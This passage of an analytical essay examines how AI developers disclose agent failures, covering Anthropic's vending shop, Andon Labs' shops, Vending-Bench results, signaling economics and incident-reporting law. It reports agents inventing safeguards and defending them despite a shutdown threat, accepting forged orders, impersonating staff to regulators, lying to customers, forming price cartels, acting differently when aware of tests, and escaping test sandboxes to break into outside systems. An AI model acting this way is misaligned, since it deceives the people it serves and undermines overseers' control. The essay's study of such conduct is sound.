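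But the effect of a warning depends on who hears it. Fortune (2026) argues that engineers, safety researchers, business buyers and investors took Anthropic's warnings as a sign of diligence, but that the company's directness about risk may now be turning ordinary users against it. Since Anthropic earns most of its revenue from businesses, a warning could help sell Claude even if it frightened the public.

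### SpaceX's film of its crashes

Eight years earlier, on 14 September 2017, SpaceX had joked about its own failures in a two-minute film called "How NOT to land an orbital rocket booster". The Los Angeles Times (2017) counted 11 disasters in it, all set to the theme of *Monty Python's Flying Circus*. Scientific American's *New SpaceX Video Shows How Not to Land a Rocket* describes boosters that crashed because they had run out of liquid oxygen or hydraulic fluid. One caption reads, "Well, technically it did land. Just not in one piece." Another calls an explosion a "rapid unscheduled disassembly".

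By then SpaceX knew how to land its boosters, so the crashes had become funny early episodes in a success story. Dunn (2017), in *SpaceX bloopers video*, wrote that Musk could poke fun at the early attempts now that the company had made 16 successful landings. The film initially skips the first of these, in December 2015, and goes straight to a booster that tipped over the following month. According to Digital Trends, Musk introduced the film as the sordid history of how the rocket "eventually managed to land in one piece and stay that way".

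The timing of a story might help to distinguish an admission from a boast. A company takes a risk when it describes a failure before it knows whether it will succeed, because it may never have a success to report. If it tells the same story after succeeding, the failure shows how much it has improved.

By this standard, Anthropic's first post was more of an admission than its second. In June 2025 the shop had lost money, and steady profits were still months away. Anthropic softened the news by adding that Andon Labs had since given the agent better tools and made it more reliable. Anthropic opened the second post, which came after the profits, with the old jokes about the losses, the blazer and the cubes, then turned to the better numbers, much as Musk had presented the crashes as the prelude to a landing.

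The Journal's trial also tested the shopkeeper before and after improvements, but the improved version failed too, much as a SpaceX booster tipped over a month after the company's first successful landing. Anthropic still directed its readers to the story.

Timing shows how much a company risked by speaking, but not whether its account is accurate. The rockets did crash, and a later account may be more useful because engineers have had time to find the causes. The company's earlier statements also matter. *SpaceX releases ‘explosive’ rocket landing blooper video* says that SpaceX's openness about its failed attempts made the later landings more satisfying to watch. Anthropic had likewise published its failures before the shop recovered, so it could boast in December without changing its earlier account. Nobody outside the company knows whether it would have published a second post if the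 shop had kept losing money.

### The July 2026 advertisement

In July 2026 Anthropic released a serious advertisement about the risks of AI, "There's hope in hard questions". It opens with a burning house. According to NDTV's *Thought It Was Satire* (2026), the shots that follow include facial-recognition surveillance, a person sleeping on the street and rows of gravestones. Voices ask whether AI can be trusted and who would stop it if necessary. TechRadar reports that the voices belong to real people Anthropic had spoken to. The film then becomes more hopeful, and Anthropic promises to be more transparent.

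Sam Altman, chief executive of Anthropic's direct competitor OpenAI, wrote on 14 July that he had thought the advertisement was satire and had checked the account's name for a misspelling. Another critic, quoted by NDTV, thought it "kinda crazy" to ask who would hit the brakes and then show a graveyard, and accused Anthropic of posturing as the good guys. Several marketing professionals objected that viewers would remember the apocalyptic images and forget the call for accountability.

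Some viewers thought the film was candid. One called it beautiful and truthful, and said that confronting the future honestly left them overwhelmed and hopeful. Others defended it as a deliberate way to build trust by acknowledging the risks. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's New AI Ad Is So Disturbing* treats this as a familiar marketing strategy. Tobacco companies used it when they moved into products they presented as less harmful, and banks adopted a confessional tone after the 2008 financial crisis. Both expected customers to reward what looked like honesty. The strategy can work whether or not the company is honest, so people who call the film truthful and people who call it a sales technique could both be right.

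Anthropic connects the risks with its product. When it announced the initiative, Anthropic said it needs to understand people's hopes and concerns to act in the public interest. On the campaign's web page, *There's hope in hard questions*, the company says it exists to answer the hardest questions about AI and builds Claude so that people and organizations can answer their own.

Investors may have been another audience. *Law's Anat Alon-Beck comments on Anthropic's new ad* (Case Western Reserve University, 2026) summarises an article in the business magazine *Inc.*, whose headline suggests investors might see the film as a pitch for a $965 billion stock market listing. Anthropic filed for a listing that October, and Mowshowitz (2026) observed in *AI #192* that its messaging to investors differed from its other rhetoric.

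In his August post, which Willison quotes, Amodei told critics to concentrate on the industry's undelivered promises "instead of all this stuff about messaging and marketing". But a company invites complaints about its marketing when it presents itself as the better choice. Fast Company Middle East argues that people then judge all its later advertising by that claim, so anything it makes can feel pandering or trivial.

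The reaction to the burning house film suggests why a company might prefer jokes. Many viewers questioned Anthropic's motives, while most of the journalists who retold the shop stories simply enjoyed them. The comparison is rough, because viewers knew the film was an advertisement and were on their guard, whereas the vending machine stories reached people as news. Ploum complained that readers don't defend themselves against advertising they take for journalism.

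The charge of advertising can go too far, however. In another announcement, Anthropic disclosed that its models had hacked several companies. On 31 July 2026, Battelle (2026), in *Five Stories To Watch*, called that announcement "somewhat thirsty", slang for craving attention. If that disclosure also counts as self-promotion, a developer can hardly report any failure without someone calling it an advertisement.

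## The case that the jokes understate the risk

An honest account of a failure can mislead people about the danger, even when it isn't meant to sell anything. Claudius sold snacks from an office fridge to people who knew they were taking part in an experiment. When it went wrong, somebody got a free drink and the shop lost a little money. A reader who laughs at this may decide that the agent is harmless, but the harm was small because the job was low-stakes. An agent with the same faults might be used to pay a company's suppliers, where its mistakes could lose far more money.

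Few people seem to have argued in print that the jokes understate the risk. The closest argument is in the safety report Andon Labs published between Anthropic's two posts. One of the lab's agents, acting as a chief executive, was waiting for Andon Labs' staff to deal with some refunds. After half an hour without a reply, it was writing in capital letters about an "EMPIRE NUCLEAR PAYMENT APOCALYPSE" and filling its records with meaningless tasks. The log is very funny, but Andon Labs thought it was easy to see how an agent prone to such escalation "could prove dangerous". In extreme cases, its agents treated matters as so urgent that they stopped using their tools efficiently.

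Andon Labs did not examine the better-known failures in the same way, so the rest of the case has to rely on the failures themselves.

### The same faults with more at stake

In a less famous episode from the safety report, an agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5 claimed to have a script that filled an Amazon shopping cart and then waited for a person to press the final button. When Axel Backlund said he didn't think the script existed, the agent insisted that the script ran on a separate server and, when pressed for details, gave its name and a list of inputs. The agent never admitted making the script up, even after he mentioned that Andon Labs might shut the agent down.

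Another agent, when asked who made sure that prices were fair, invented a pricing team of four people with names and job titles, and said that at least two of them reviewed every change. In both cases the agent had made up a safeguard. Andon Labs would not have believed in either safeguard because it had built the system, but an outsider might have.

The table compares five failures with what the same fault could do in a more important job. The last column is conjecture.

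| What happened | The fault behind it | What kept the harm small | The same fault with more at stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent told customers to pay into an account it had made up | It presented an invention as a fact | The customers were Anthropic's staff, buying snacks | Clients of a large firm send their payments to a stranger |
| Two agents accepted forged board papers and made everything free | They gave way on who was entitled to give them orders | The forger was a journalist testing the system | A criminal forges an instruction to move a company's money |
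| An agent offered someone a job at $10 an hour | It exceeded its authority and didn't check the law | It had no power to hire anyone | An agent that can hire people makes unlawful contracts with them |
| An agent described a purchasing script that did not exist | It invented a procedure and defended it under questioning | The man asking the questions knew the system | An auditor relies on a human check that nobody carries out |
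| An agent treated a slow reply as an apocalypse | Its language escalated until it lost sight of its task | It only wrote notes to itself | An agent at a payments company freezes accounts because a reply is late |

The forged board papers look worse in the original exchange than in most retellings. *We Let AI Run Our Office Vending Machine* (The Wall Street Journal, 2025) reports that Claudius warned Seymour Cash that the notes appeared fabricated and that someone was attempting fraud. Seymour Cash told it to get one of four named employees to confirm the meeting before following the notes. Both agents then gave in. They had recognised the forgery and knew how to check it, so better detection of fakes would not have been enough. They also needed to keep insisting on the check, however long the conversation went on.

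Companies will presumably supervise agents more closely when they give them more important jobs, which would make the table much less alarming. Banks already confirm unusual payments, whoever requests them. But Andon Labs' experience suggests that supervision may not keep up. With only seven machines, its staff could follow almost every customer conversation on Slack, but they could not also read all of the agents' reasoning and messages to each other, so other AI models did part of the monitoring. To save money, Andon Labs showed these models only a short stretch of messages at a time, and it admits that they often could not tell whether an agent was telling the truth.

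### Two incident databases

Two public databases of AI incidents list the *Journal*'s trial. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs one of them, a monitor that separates incidents, in which an AI system has caused harm, from hazards, in which it plausibly could. The OECD's *AI-Run Vending Machines Suffer Financial Losses and Manipulation in Real-World Trials* classes the trial as an incident, on the grounds that the agent's decisions on prices and sales led directly to a financial loss, and that the harm came from both the use of the system and its failure to resist manipulation. An AI system wrote this reasoning, and the OECD warns that entries do not represent its official views.

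The other is the AI Incident Database, which also emphasises the money. The title of its entry refers to financial losses that Anthropic's agent reportedly caused at the newspaper's headquarters.

The loss is a poor reason to take the trial seriously, because it was small and the organisers wanted people to attack the agent. A measure of harm done includes the price of the fish and the PlayStation, but not what people might have achieved with the forged papers in a business with more to steal. The OECD entry also mentions the manipulation and the agent's illegal offers, which are better reasons for concern. The listings show that the trial meets a formal definition of an incident, but they provide little evidence of how dangerous the agent would be elsewhere.

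### Luna's shop in San Francisco

Andon Labs has since put agents in charge of businesses that deal with landlords, employees and passers-by. Luna's shop opened on 10 April 2026, on a three-year lease at $7,500 a month. Luna runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which is newer than the models in Anthropic's two posts.

Many of Luna's mistakes resemble Claudius's. Spider's Web's *Jedyny taki sklep na świecie. Żabka Nano przy tym się chowa* (2026), a Polish article based on reporting by *The New York Times*, says one employee complained that Luna constantly ordered candles in every size and scent. It also bought 1,000 disposable toilet-seat covers for the staff and then put them on sale in the shop. World Journal's *全美首家AI設計經營商店金山開業 只招2名人類員工協助*, a Chinese-language account of an NBC report, says Luna told NBC by phone that it had ordered a tea that suited the brand perfectly. Minutes later, it sent a panicked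 email saying that the shop sold no tea and that it didn't know why it had said otherwise.

The press kept the comic tone, as in Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026). But this shop has employees, and some of the mistakes affected them. SFist reports that Luna failed to schedule anyone for the opening day and had to get an employee to come in at the last minute. Later scheduling errors closed the shop for several days. The staff earn $22 to $24 an hour, without health insurance. According to bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, a Ukrainian summary of Bloomberg's reporting, people at Andon Labs handle the pay if Luna cancels a shift, but an ordinary employer might not be so careful.

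*The AI store manager fired its first human* (Stan, 2026) describes a less dramatic event than the August 2026 headlines, which announced that Luna had fired a human being. The employee had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier but lost track of it, so it only issued warnings and arranged extra training. Eventually Andon Labs told it to search its memory for its own rules and consider whether the employee was still a good fit. Luna then recommended dismissal, and people at the company reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. Lukas Petersson said that a human boss would probably have acted much sooner.

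The fault was forgetfulness, which had also been a problem with the vending machines. It helped the employee for months, until the company reminded Luna of the rules. Luna then applied them, and the employee lost the job. Staff can't easily plan around a manager who forgets a policy for months and then remembers it. But the episode isn't evidence that Luna was ruthless, and it doesn't show what Luna would have done alone, because Andon Labs started the process and made the final decision.

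The shop has not made money either. Luna predicted a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*. By late April the shop had lost about $13,000. Observer reported that Luna later put the shop's monthly costs at roughly $14,300 and its revenue at $6,000 to $8,000. The shop was still not profitable in mid-August. The local news site SFGATE visited in September and found no customers and nothing useful to buy, according to the summary in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

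These losses are weaker evidence of incompetence than they seem. The founders never expected the shop to make much money, and Felix Johnson, who leads its human staff, told Axios "We're not pushing sales" in *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026). He said they were watching to see what went right and wrong. In *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, Barmann (2026) saw no clear purpose for the shop except to market Andon Labs, and admitted that his coverage of the firing was helping to do that.

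### Mona's café in Stockholm

The Stockholm café run by Mona, an agent based on Google's Gemini, got more favorable early coverage in some of the press. On 15 May, PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) reported takings of 44,000 kronor, about $4,700, in two weeks. One customer had paid $952 for 300 coffees to give away, and a start-up had paid $317 to have a pastry named after it for three months.

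Three days earlier, *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) had reported much gloomier figures from the Associated Press. The café had sold $5,700 worth of goods since mid-April and spent more than $16,000 of its $21,000 budget. Andon Labs hoped that most of this spending was for setup. By November, setup costs no longer explained the café's results. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reports that the café was still unprofitable. On most days it recorded fewer than ten purchases, and on many of those days the fees for running the AI model matched or exceeded revenue.

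Most of Mona's comic failures involve ordering stock. It ordered 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of employees, and canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu required. Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs blamed Mona's limited context window, which eventually no longer included its old orders. A barista, Kajetan Grzelczak, put the surplus on a "wall of shame".

Other failures did more harm than wasting shelf space. Mona missed the main wholesaler's deadlines five times and placed expensive emergency orders, one of which arrived at 5 a.m. and brought a barista in on his day off. It messaged staff at all hours of the night and ignored leave requests, according to B1 TV's *În Stockholm a apărut prima cafenea administrată de AI*, a Romanian report that draws on AFP. It also wrote to city regulators in the names of two Andon Labs employees. Mona did this for the alcohol licence on the assumption that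 officials would give a human priority over an AI, according to Observer.

Those emails are more serious than the tomatoes, but they would look unremarkable on Grzelczak's wall. They also differed from the usual blunder because Mona had a goal, judged that an honest application would do worse, and pretended to be someone else. Luna had reasoned similarly when it decided not to tell job applicants that it was an AI.

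Grzelczak, who works for Mona, calls it a surprisingly good boss in *Stockholms-fiket som drivs av AI-Mona*, a Swedish report by Dagens PS. He says it communicates well and lets him add his own items to the menu, and that the café is much nicer than other places he has worked. Petersson says the business also passed an inspection by Sweden's labour authorities. Urja Risal, a researcher quoted by AFP, hoped more people would talk to Mona and think about the real risks of having an AI manager. Her hope is an argument for running such experiments in public, provided that visitors hear about the emails as well as the gloves.

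### When agents get better at business

Even if all of this is right, it may concern the wrong danger. The agents in the funny stories were bad at their jobs, and better models may stop making those mistakes. Petersson told Lichtenberg that the vending machine at Anthropic was doing so well after six months that it had become "a bit boring". After a year, he doubted that humans could do much better. If he is right, much of the table above will soon be out of date, and the agent to worry about will be a capable one that makes money by lying.

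Andon Labs has looked for such behavior in a harder version of its simulation. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, an agent runs a vending business for a simulated year, faces suppliers who try to cheat it, and gets a score averaged over five runs. In a competitive version, Vending-Bench Arena, several agents run machines at the same location and can email, trade with and pay one another.

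Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, turned $500 into about $8,000 on average, compared with less than $5,500 for Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Andon Labs, quoted in Inc., found that it also took "concerning actions more often than prior models". It lied to suppliers about exclusivity and to customers about refunds. Radio Royal reports that it prided itself on saving hundreds of dollars by "refund avoidance". In the competition, it formed a cartel with rivals to fix prices, and the price of bottled water rose to $3.

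In August 2025, Andon Labs reported that practically all the deception it had found involved making something up to please a customer. Opus 4.6's dishonesty was of a different kind, because it deceived customers to keep their money.

The next models only partly continue the trend. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that the model behaved better but performed worse. Opus 4.8 still fixed prices, though less often, and Andon Labs found none of the other deception or power-seeking it had seen in recent Claude models. But Opus 4.8 sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 did, and in one run it paid more than $9,000 for a worthless "membership" upgrade. Andon Labs compared its failures to those of much worse models. Since incompetence returned in a newer model, developers can't assume that their agents will steadily become more competent.

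Two weeks later, Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reported a partial return to the earlier misconduct. Claude Fable 5 told a supplier about a cheaper competing offer as a negotiating trick. In a further set of simulations, it formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs, against 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. With so few runs, a gap that wide would appear by chance about one time in ten even if the two models were equally likely to collude. In its recorded reasoning from one run, Fable 5 ruled out price-fixing as "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", but later considered proposing it anyway because an agreement could pass as "market stabilization".

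None of this made Fable 5 a good trader. It finished behind Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in the competition, and GPT-5.5 never accepted an invitation to collude. Dishonesty and business skill don't always go together, so the objection is too simple if it assumes that only highly competent agents cause grave failures.

Claude Opus 5 did combine the two in July, although some coverage confused its results. *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* (2026) reports that it won a competition with a record $11,182 by repeatedly lying and breaking deals. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* also attributes that figure to the competition. But the record comes from a separate test in which each agent runs its business alone, as TechFeed's Japanese summary of the results makes clear. In the competition, Opus 5 made about $7,000 and came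 second to GPT-5.6 Sol, which made about $7,400.

The misconduct itself is less in doubt. Opus 5 broke 11 agreements with its rivals, invented competing offers to put pressure on suppliers, and ignored complaints that should have led to refunds. GPT-5.6 Sol had started the trouble by persuading the others to accept a minimum price and then immediately undercutting them. TechFeed contrasts these results with Anthropic's claim, days earlier, that Opus 5 had the lowest rate of deceptive behavior among its recent models. Both can be true, since a model that rarely deceives people in Anthropic's tests might do so more often when competing in business.

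There are three reasons to be cautious about these results. First, the competition rewards ruthlessness. When Andon Labs ran it with another Claude model, Mythos Preview, the instructions threatened to shut down agents that made too little money. This detail comes from *Andon Labs*, a page on the hugobowne GitHub site with notes on the system card, Anthropic's published report on the model. Second, the models often realise that they are in a simulation. Fable 5 noted that it could reasonably skip a payment because the customers were not real, and a model that reasons this way might treat real customers better. Third, Andon Labs has a commercial interest in alarming results.

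A model's awareness that it is in a simulation is only partly reassuring. Fable 5 refused to commit insurance fraud even when Andon Labs tried to make it, but it was willing to lie in negotiations and fix prices. Andon Labs speculated that the model might be avoiding what is easy to detect rather than what does the most harm, but warned against reading too much into one test. Opus 4.8 seemed to turn down unethical actions to avoid punishment. An agent with those motives would behave worst where people were least likely to look. Mona and Luna deceived real regulators and job applicants even though they had no rivals to beat.

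### What a collection of funny failures leaves out

Funny stories about agent failures can't show how often agents do serious harm, however many a developer publishes, because a failure that seriously hurt somebody would not make a funny story. They can show what kinds of mistakes agents make, but even then the sample is skewed towards mistakes that an ordinary reader can recognise at a glance, such as setting a silly price for a metal cube. A false claim about a competing offer is harder to spot because it looks like normal business correspondence until someone checks whether the offer existed.

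The stories may also lead people to underrate what agents can do. Backlund has complained about this, and although he has a product to sell, the coverage of Mona partly supports his complaint. Landymore says the café is going "about as well as you'd expect", then reports that Mona arranged the electricity and internet, advertised for staff and obtained permits for outdoor seating. Few readers would have expected that much from an AI agent a year or two earlier. Similarly, in December 2025 the *Journal*'s readers learned of an agent that gave away its stock. Two months later, a newer model from the same company was running a profitable simulated business and organising a cartel.

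Underrating the agents' abilities makes it easier to underrate the risk, since an agent has to negotiate and track its rivals' prices to run a cartel. But people who laughed at the shops were partly right. Mona was still losing money in November 2026, long after Petersson had said that AI could match people at running a vending machine, though he had also said that cafés and shops were messier. An accurate picture should include both agents that can't run a café and agents that cheat their suppliers, which are sometimes the same agents.

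No study appears to have measured what people conclude from the shop stories, so the claim that they lead to complacency is still a guess. The stories could just as well make people cautious, but only about some risks. A business owner who has read about the free PlayStation would probably hesitate to give an agent the company credit card, but might see no reason to read the emails of an agent that was making a profit.

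## What a voluntary admission shows about honesty

Anthropic volunteered the story of its shop's losses, and some readers will trust the company more because it did. A fully candid developer would publish even its embarrassing failures, while a selective one would publish an unrepresentative selection, and real developers fall somewhere in between. The story is evidence of Anthropic's candor only if a selective developer would have been less likely to publish it.

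### Costly signals

Economists use the term "costly signal" for an act that shows a quality because people who lack it would find the act too difficult or expensive. *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) uses the idea to explain how employers can learn something about a worker's ability from their education, even if the worker learned nothing useful from it.

In his example, some workers are worth 1 to an employer and others are worth 2, but the employer can't tell them apart when hiring. A unit of education costs the less productive workers 1 and the more productive workers 0.5, counting effort as well as money. Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units of education and 1 to everyone else. The less productive workers don't get the education because they would have to spend 1.5 to gain 1, while the more productive workers do because they spend only 0.75 for the same gain.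 The employer is therefore right to treat the educated workers as the more productive ones.

Any requirement between 1 and 2 units has this effect. If the employer asked for only half a unit, even the less productive workers would spend 0.5 to gain 1, so everyone would get the certificate and the employer would learn nothing from it. The certificate would also be useless if education cost everyone the same, because all workers would make the same choice.

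A story about tungsten cubes is like the half-unit certificate. It describes so little harm that a developer with a lot to hide could tell it almost as easily as one with nothing to hide.

Admitting a serious failure is riskier than admitting a funny one because regulators, reporters and customers will ask what else has gone wrong. Those questions do more damage to a developer that has been hiding things, but also to one that has had many accidents, however honest it is. Admitting a serious failure may therefore be as much evidence of a developer's safety record as of its honesty.

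Spence meant his model for people who seldom appear in a market, such as job-seekers. For more prominent participants, he thought, a reputation for reliable signals could partly replace signaling costs. AI developers publish constantly, so they have such a reputation to protect. That gives them a reason to be honest, but it also gives developers that disclose selectively a reason to imitate candid ones. Bird (2018), in *Dynamic Disclosure with Uncertain Disclosure Costs*, describes a model by Anne Beyer and Ronald Dye in which honest managers disclose whatever they know, and self-interested managers sometimes disclose bad news too so that investors will think they are honest.

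### A worked example

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which an admission should change a reader's mind. The figures here are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that a developer is candid. One of the developer's agents then fails in a funny way. Candid developers publish such failures 90% of the time, and selective developers publish them 80% of the time because people enjoy them. If the developer publishes, the chance that it is candid becomes

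(0.5 × 0.9) ÷ (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 0.45 ÷ 0.85 ≈ 53%.

The reader has learned almost nothing. Now suppose that the failure is serious, that candid developers publish such failures unprompted 80% of the time, and that selective developers do so 10% of the time. If the developer publishes, the chance becomes

(0.5 × 0.8) ÷ (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.40 ÷ 0.45 ≈ 89%.

The difference arises because a candid developer is eight times as likely as a selective one to publish the serious failure, but only 1.125 times as likely to publish the funny one. With these figures, a developer would have to publish eighteen funny failures to persuade a reader as much as it could by admitting one serious failure. This assumes that each story is independent evidence. But a developer that finds its funny stories popular will probably publish more of them, whatever it does about serious failures, so the later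 stories add little evidence.

An admission is much weaker evidence of candor if it was prompted. When a reporter already has the story, or a victim is about to complain, a selective developer may publish first to control the account. If it would do so 40% of the time, the same admission raises the chance that the developer is candid to only 67%. Readers therefore need to know who else knew about a failure when the developer published it.

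### Why silence may not give a developer away

Readers might not need admissions if silence were enough to expose a developer that discloses failures selectively. Two economists showed in 1981 when silence would be enough. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagines someone selling apples in closed boxes that hold up to 100 each. The seller can say as little as he likes, but he can't lie, because buyers can count the apples afterwards. If he says nothing, buyers conclude that the box is empty, since a seller with even three apples would have said so. If he says that there are at least six, they conclude that there are exactly six, so he can do no better than tell them the true number.

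Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) reaches the same conclusion about a salesman who can conceal facts about his product but can't misreport them. Buyers assume he would conceal a fact only if it was very unfavorable, so he reveals everything.

By this reasoning, a developer would gain nothing by hiding its worst failures, but only under demanding conditions. Disclosure must cost nothing, outsiders must be able to check what they hear, and they must know that the seller has the information. Grossman's buyers know that the seller has counted the apples. Milgrom points out that his buyers can, in effect, verify the statement "I have reported everything I know," which readers of an AI developer's blog cannot do.

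Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers keep quiet about information, such as earnings forecasts, whose release would not affect the company's future earnings. His answer, which he summarizes in *Optimal Disclosure Decisions When There are Penalties for Nondisclosure* (2015), is that a seller with bad news can keep quiet and pass for one with no news when outsiders don't know whether the seller has any information.

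An invented example shows how much a seller could hide. Suppose buyers think there is a 50% chance that the apple seller has counted his apples, and that his box is equally likely to hold any number up to 100. If he says nothing, he may not know the number, in which case the box holds 50 apples on average, or he may be hiding a low count. Weighing both possibilities, buyers will pay for about 41 apples, so a seller who has counted fewer than that does better to stay silent. Even if buyers are 90% sure that he has counted, he gains by hiding any count below about 24.

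AI developers are often like the seller who may not have counted. Many of their failures happen in their own tests or offices, so outsiders can't tell whether there is anything to disclose. If Anthropic had never mentioned its shop, few people would have taken the silence as bad news.

The worked example shows how much this uncertainty protects a selective developer. If outsiders know that a serious failure has happened and the developer says nothing, the chance that it is candid falls from 50% to 18%. If they think there is a 20% chance of such a failure, silence lowers the figure only to 46%, because most silent developers of either kind have nothing to report.

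Readers also have limited time. In a second version of Milgrom's model, the buyer can take in only a few facts, and the salesman reports the most favorable ones. The buyer therefore assumes that every missing fact is no better than the worst one reported. Someone who read comic failure stories this way would assume that every unpublished failure was at least as bad as the worst published one. Probably few people read a story about a blazer that suspiciously.

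Outsiders can sometimes tell later that a company withheld bad news. *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers* (Jung and Kwon, 1988) suggests that if investors learn of bad news by themselves, and managers then reveal that it is less bad than people feared, the managers probably had the information already. An AI developer could similarly show that it had withheld a failure if, the day after a victim complained, it published a reconstruction that must have taken weeks to prepare.

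A developer that wanted readers to be able to learn something from its silence could announce its tests before running them, so that readers would know to ask for the results. Anthropic took a small step in that direction when it promised updates on the shop.

### The price of a funny admission

Defenders of the funny stories can reply that publishing them carries risks. Customers may doubt a product that gives away its stock, rivals may quote the story when competing for a contract, and people may notice when a developer that often publishes failures stops. In the worked example, these risks would lower the 80% chance that a selective developer publishes a funny failure. If that chance fell to 30%, publication would be real evidence of candor, raising the probability that the developer is candid to 75%.

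However, doubtful customers and hostile rivals are a problem for both candid and selective developers. Spence's model requires a cost that differs between the two. If every developer lost the same amount of business by publishing, readers couldn't tell from the loss alone which kind of developer they were dealing with.

The burden of forming a habit is more promising, because it falls mainly on a developer that expects to have something to hide. Bird studied a similar effect in a model of firms that decide, in each of two periods, whether to disclose their profits. Investors don't know how much disclosure costs each firm. When a firm discloses in the first period, they infer that its costs are low and judge it more harshly if it says nothing in the second. Firms anticipate this, which generally makes low-cost firms more likely to disclose and high-cost firms less likely.

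Investors know that a firm has a profit figure every period, but readers don't know when a developer has had a failure. A developer that regularly publishes funny failures also leads readers to expect more funny ones. If Anthropic stopped writing about its shop, people who had followed the story might wonder why, but they would have no reason to notice that it had kept quiet about a serious failure elsewhere.

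Higher costs also make silence easier to excuse. Bird credits Boyan Jovanovic and Robert Verrecchia with showing that when disclosure is expensive, even a firm with fairly good news may decide not to publish it, so outsiders can no longer assume the worst about a firm that says nothing. If funny admissions are expensive, a developer deserves more credit for making one, but outsiders also have less reason to suspect a developer that stays silent.

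Lost business would be the plainest evidence of a cost. Customers might mention the story when cancelling contracts, or a developer's new contracts might fall after publication while those of similar developers did not. A rival might quote the story in its sales material. Internal messages showing that staff opposed publication because they expected to lose customers would be especially useful, since a developer has to decide whether to publish before it knows what the story will cost.

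There appears to be no public evidence that publishing a funny failure harms a developer, and Anthropic's decision to publish a second account suggests that the first did not hurt it much. Even clear evidence of harm would not show whether the prospect of it deters selective developers in particular. To learn that, researchers would need to know about developers that had a funny failure and kept it quiet, and such cases would normally come to light only through a leak or a former employee.

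### Compulsory incident reporting

Governments can also require developers to report certain failures, as California did in SB 53, a law on the most powerful AI models, and the European Union did in its AI Act. The table gives the terms of SB 53 as signed in September 2025 and of the AI Act as adopted in 2024.

| | California's SB 53 | The EU's AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or have begun to | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes above 10²⁵ operations |
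| What they must report | Death or injury after someone steals or tampers with a model, or after the developer loses control of it; harm from a catastrophic risk; a model that deceives its developer to escape controls, outside a test meant to provoke this, in a way that makes catastrophe materially more likely | Incidents that lead to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment |
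| How quickly | Within 15 days of discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | "Without undue delay" |
| Who receives the report | The state's Office of Emergency Services, or another suitable authority in the 24-hour cases | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation, for developers with annual revenue above $500 million | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

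A report that the law requires is weak evidence of candor. If candid and selective developers both obey the law, they both file, so a reader who thought a developer had a 50% chance of being candid should think the same after it files. Filing shows that the developer is willing to comply, perhaps only because it fears the penalty.

Under these laws, a developer's silence should be stronger evidence that it has had no reportable incident, because failing to report one is illegal. But officials still have to find out about unreported incidents, which is the difficulty Dye identified. SB 53 helps by protecting employees who raise concerns and by letting members of the public report incidents.

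The public learns less than officials do, because neither law requires developers to publish their incident reports. California exempts the reports from its public-records law. From 2027, the state's Office of Emergency Services must produce an annual summary, but it will combine and anonymize the information. People may therefore learn roughly how often serious incidents happen, but not which developers had them.

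Heavier penalties can reduce disclosure. In Dye's 2015 paper, a seller must pay damages to the buyer if an investigator finds that he withheld information. The seller discloses less often as the damages rise, over a wide range of conditions. The equations suggest that this happens because buyers expect compensation if they have been misled, so they will pay more when the seller says nothing, which makes silence more profitable. This shouldn't happen under SB 53 or the AI Act, because the fines go to public authorities, not customers. It could happen under a law that made developers compensate their customers for undisclosed failures.

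Both laws leave many failures for developers to disclose voluntarily. Nothing Claudius did in the office shop came near either threshold. California's definition might also not cover an agent breaking into other companies' computers without injuring anyone, as Anthropic's models did in 2026, although in Europe that could count as serious harm to property. Failures like these break-ins are the best test of candor, because they are serious enough that a developer that discloses selectively would want to hide them, and the law may not require it to report them.

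## How developers reported failures that reached outsiders

During 2026, Claude models broke into the computer systems of several outside organisations while Anthropic was testing them. The first organisations Anthropic contacted had not noticed the break-ins, so the company could probably have kept quiet. Its decision to publish is therefore better evidence of candor than any number of funny stories about metal cubes. The strength of that evidence depends on who else knew, how long the company took to disclose the break-ins and whether its account was accurate.

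OpenAI faced a similar decision in July, when its agents attacked another company. Both developers later reported smaller incidents on government websites.

### Hugging Face and the Claude break-ins

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data. The agents were taking a cybersecurity test and had escaped an environment meant to keep them off the internet. Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July. According to OpenAI's August technical report, the company discovered on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. It made this public the next day.

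The announcement prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs. The review began on 23 July and had found three break-ins by the next day. In each test, Anthropic had asked a model to break into a fictional company's computers and find a hidden piece of information, and had told it that everything was a simulation with no internet access. But the model could reach the internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the partner whose test environment it was using.

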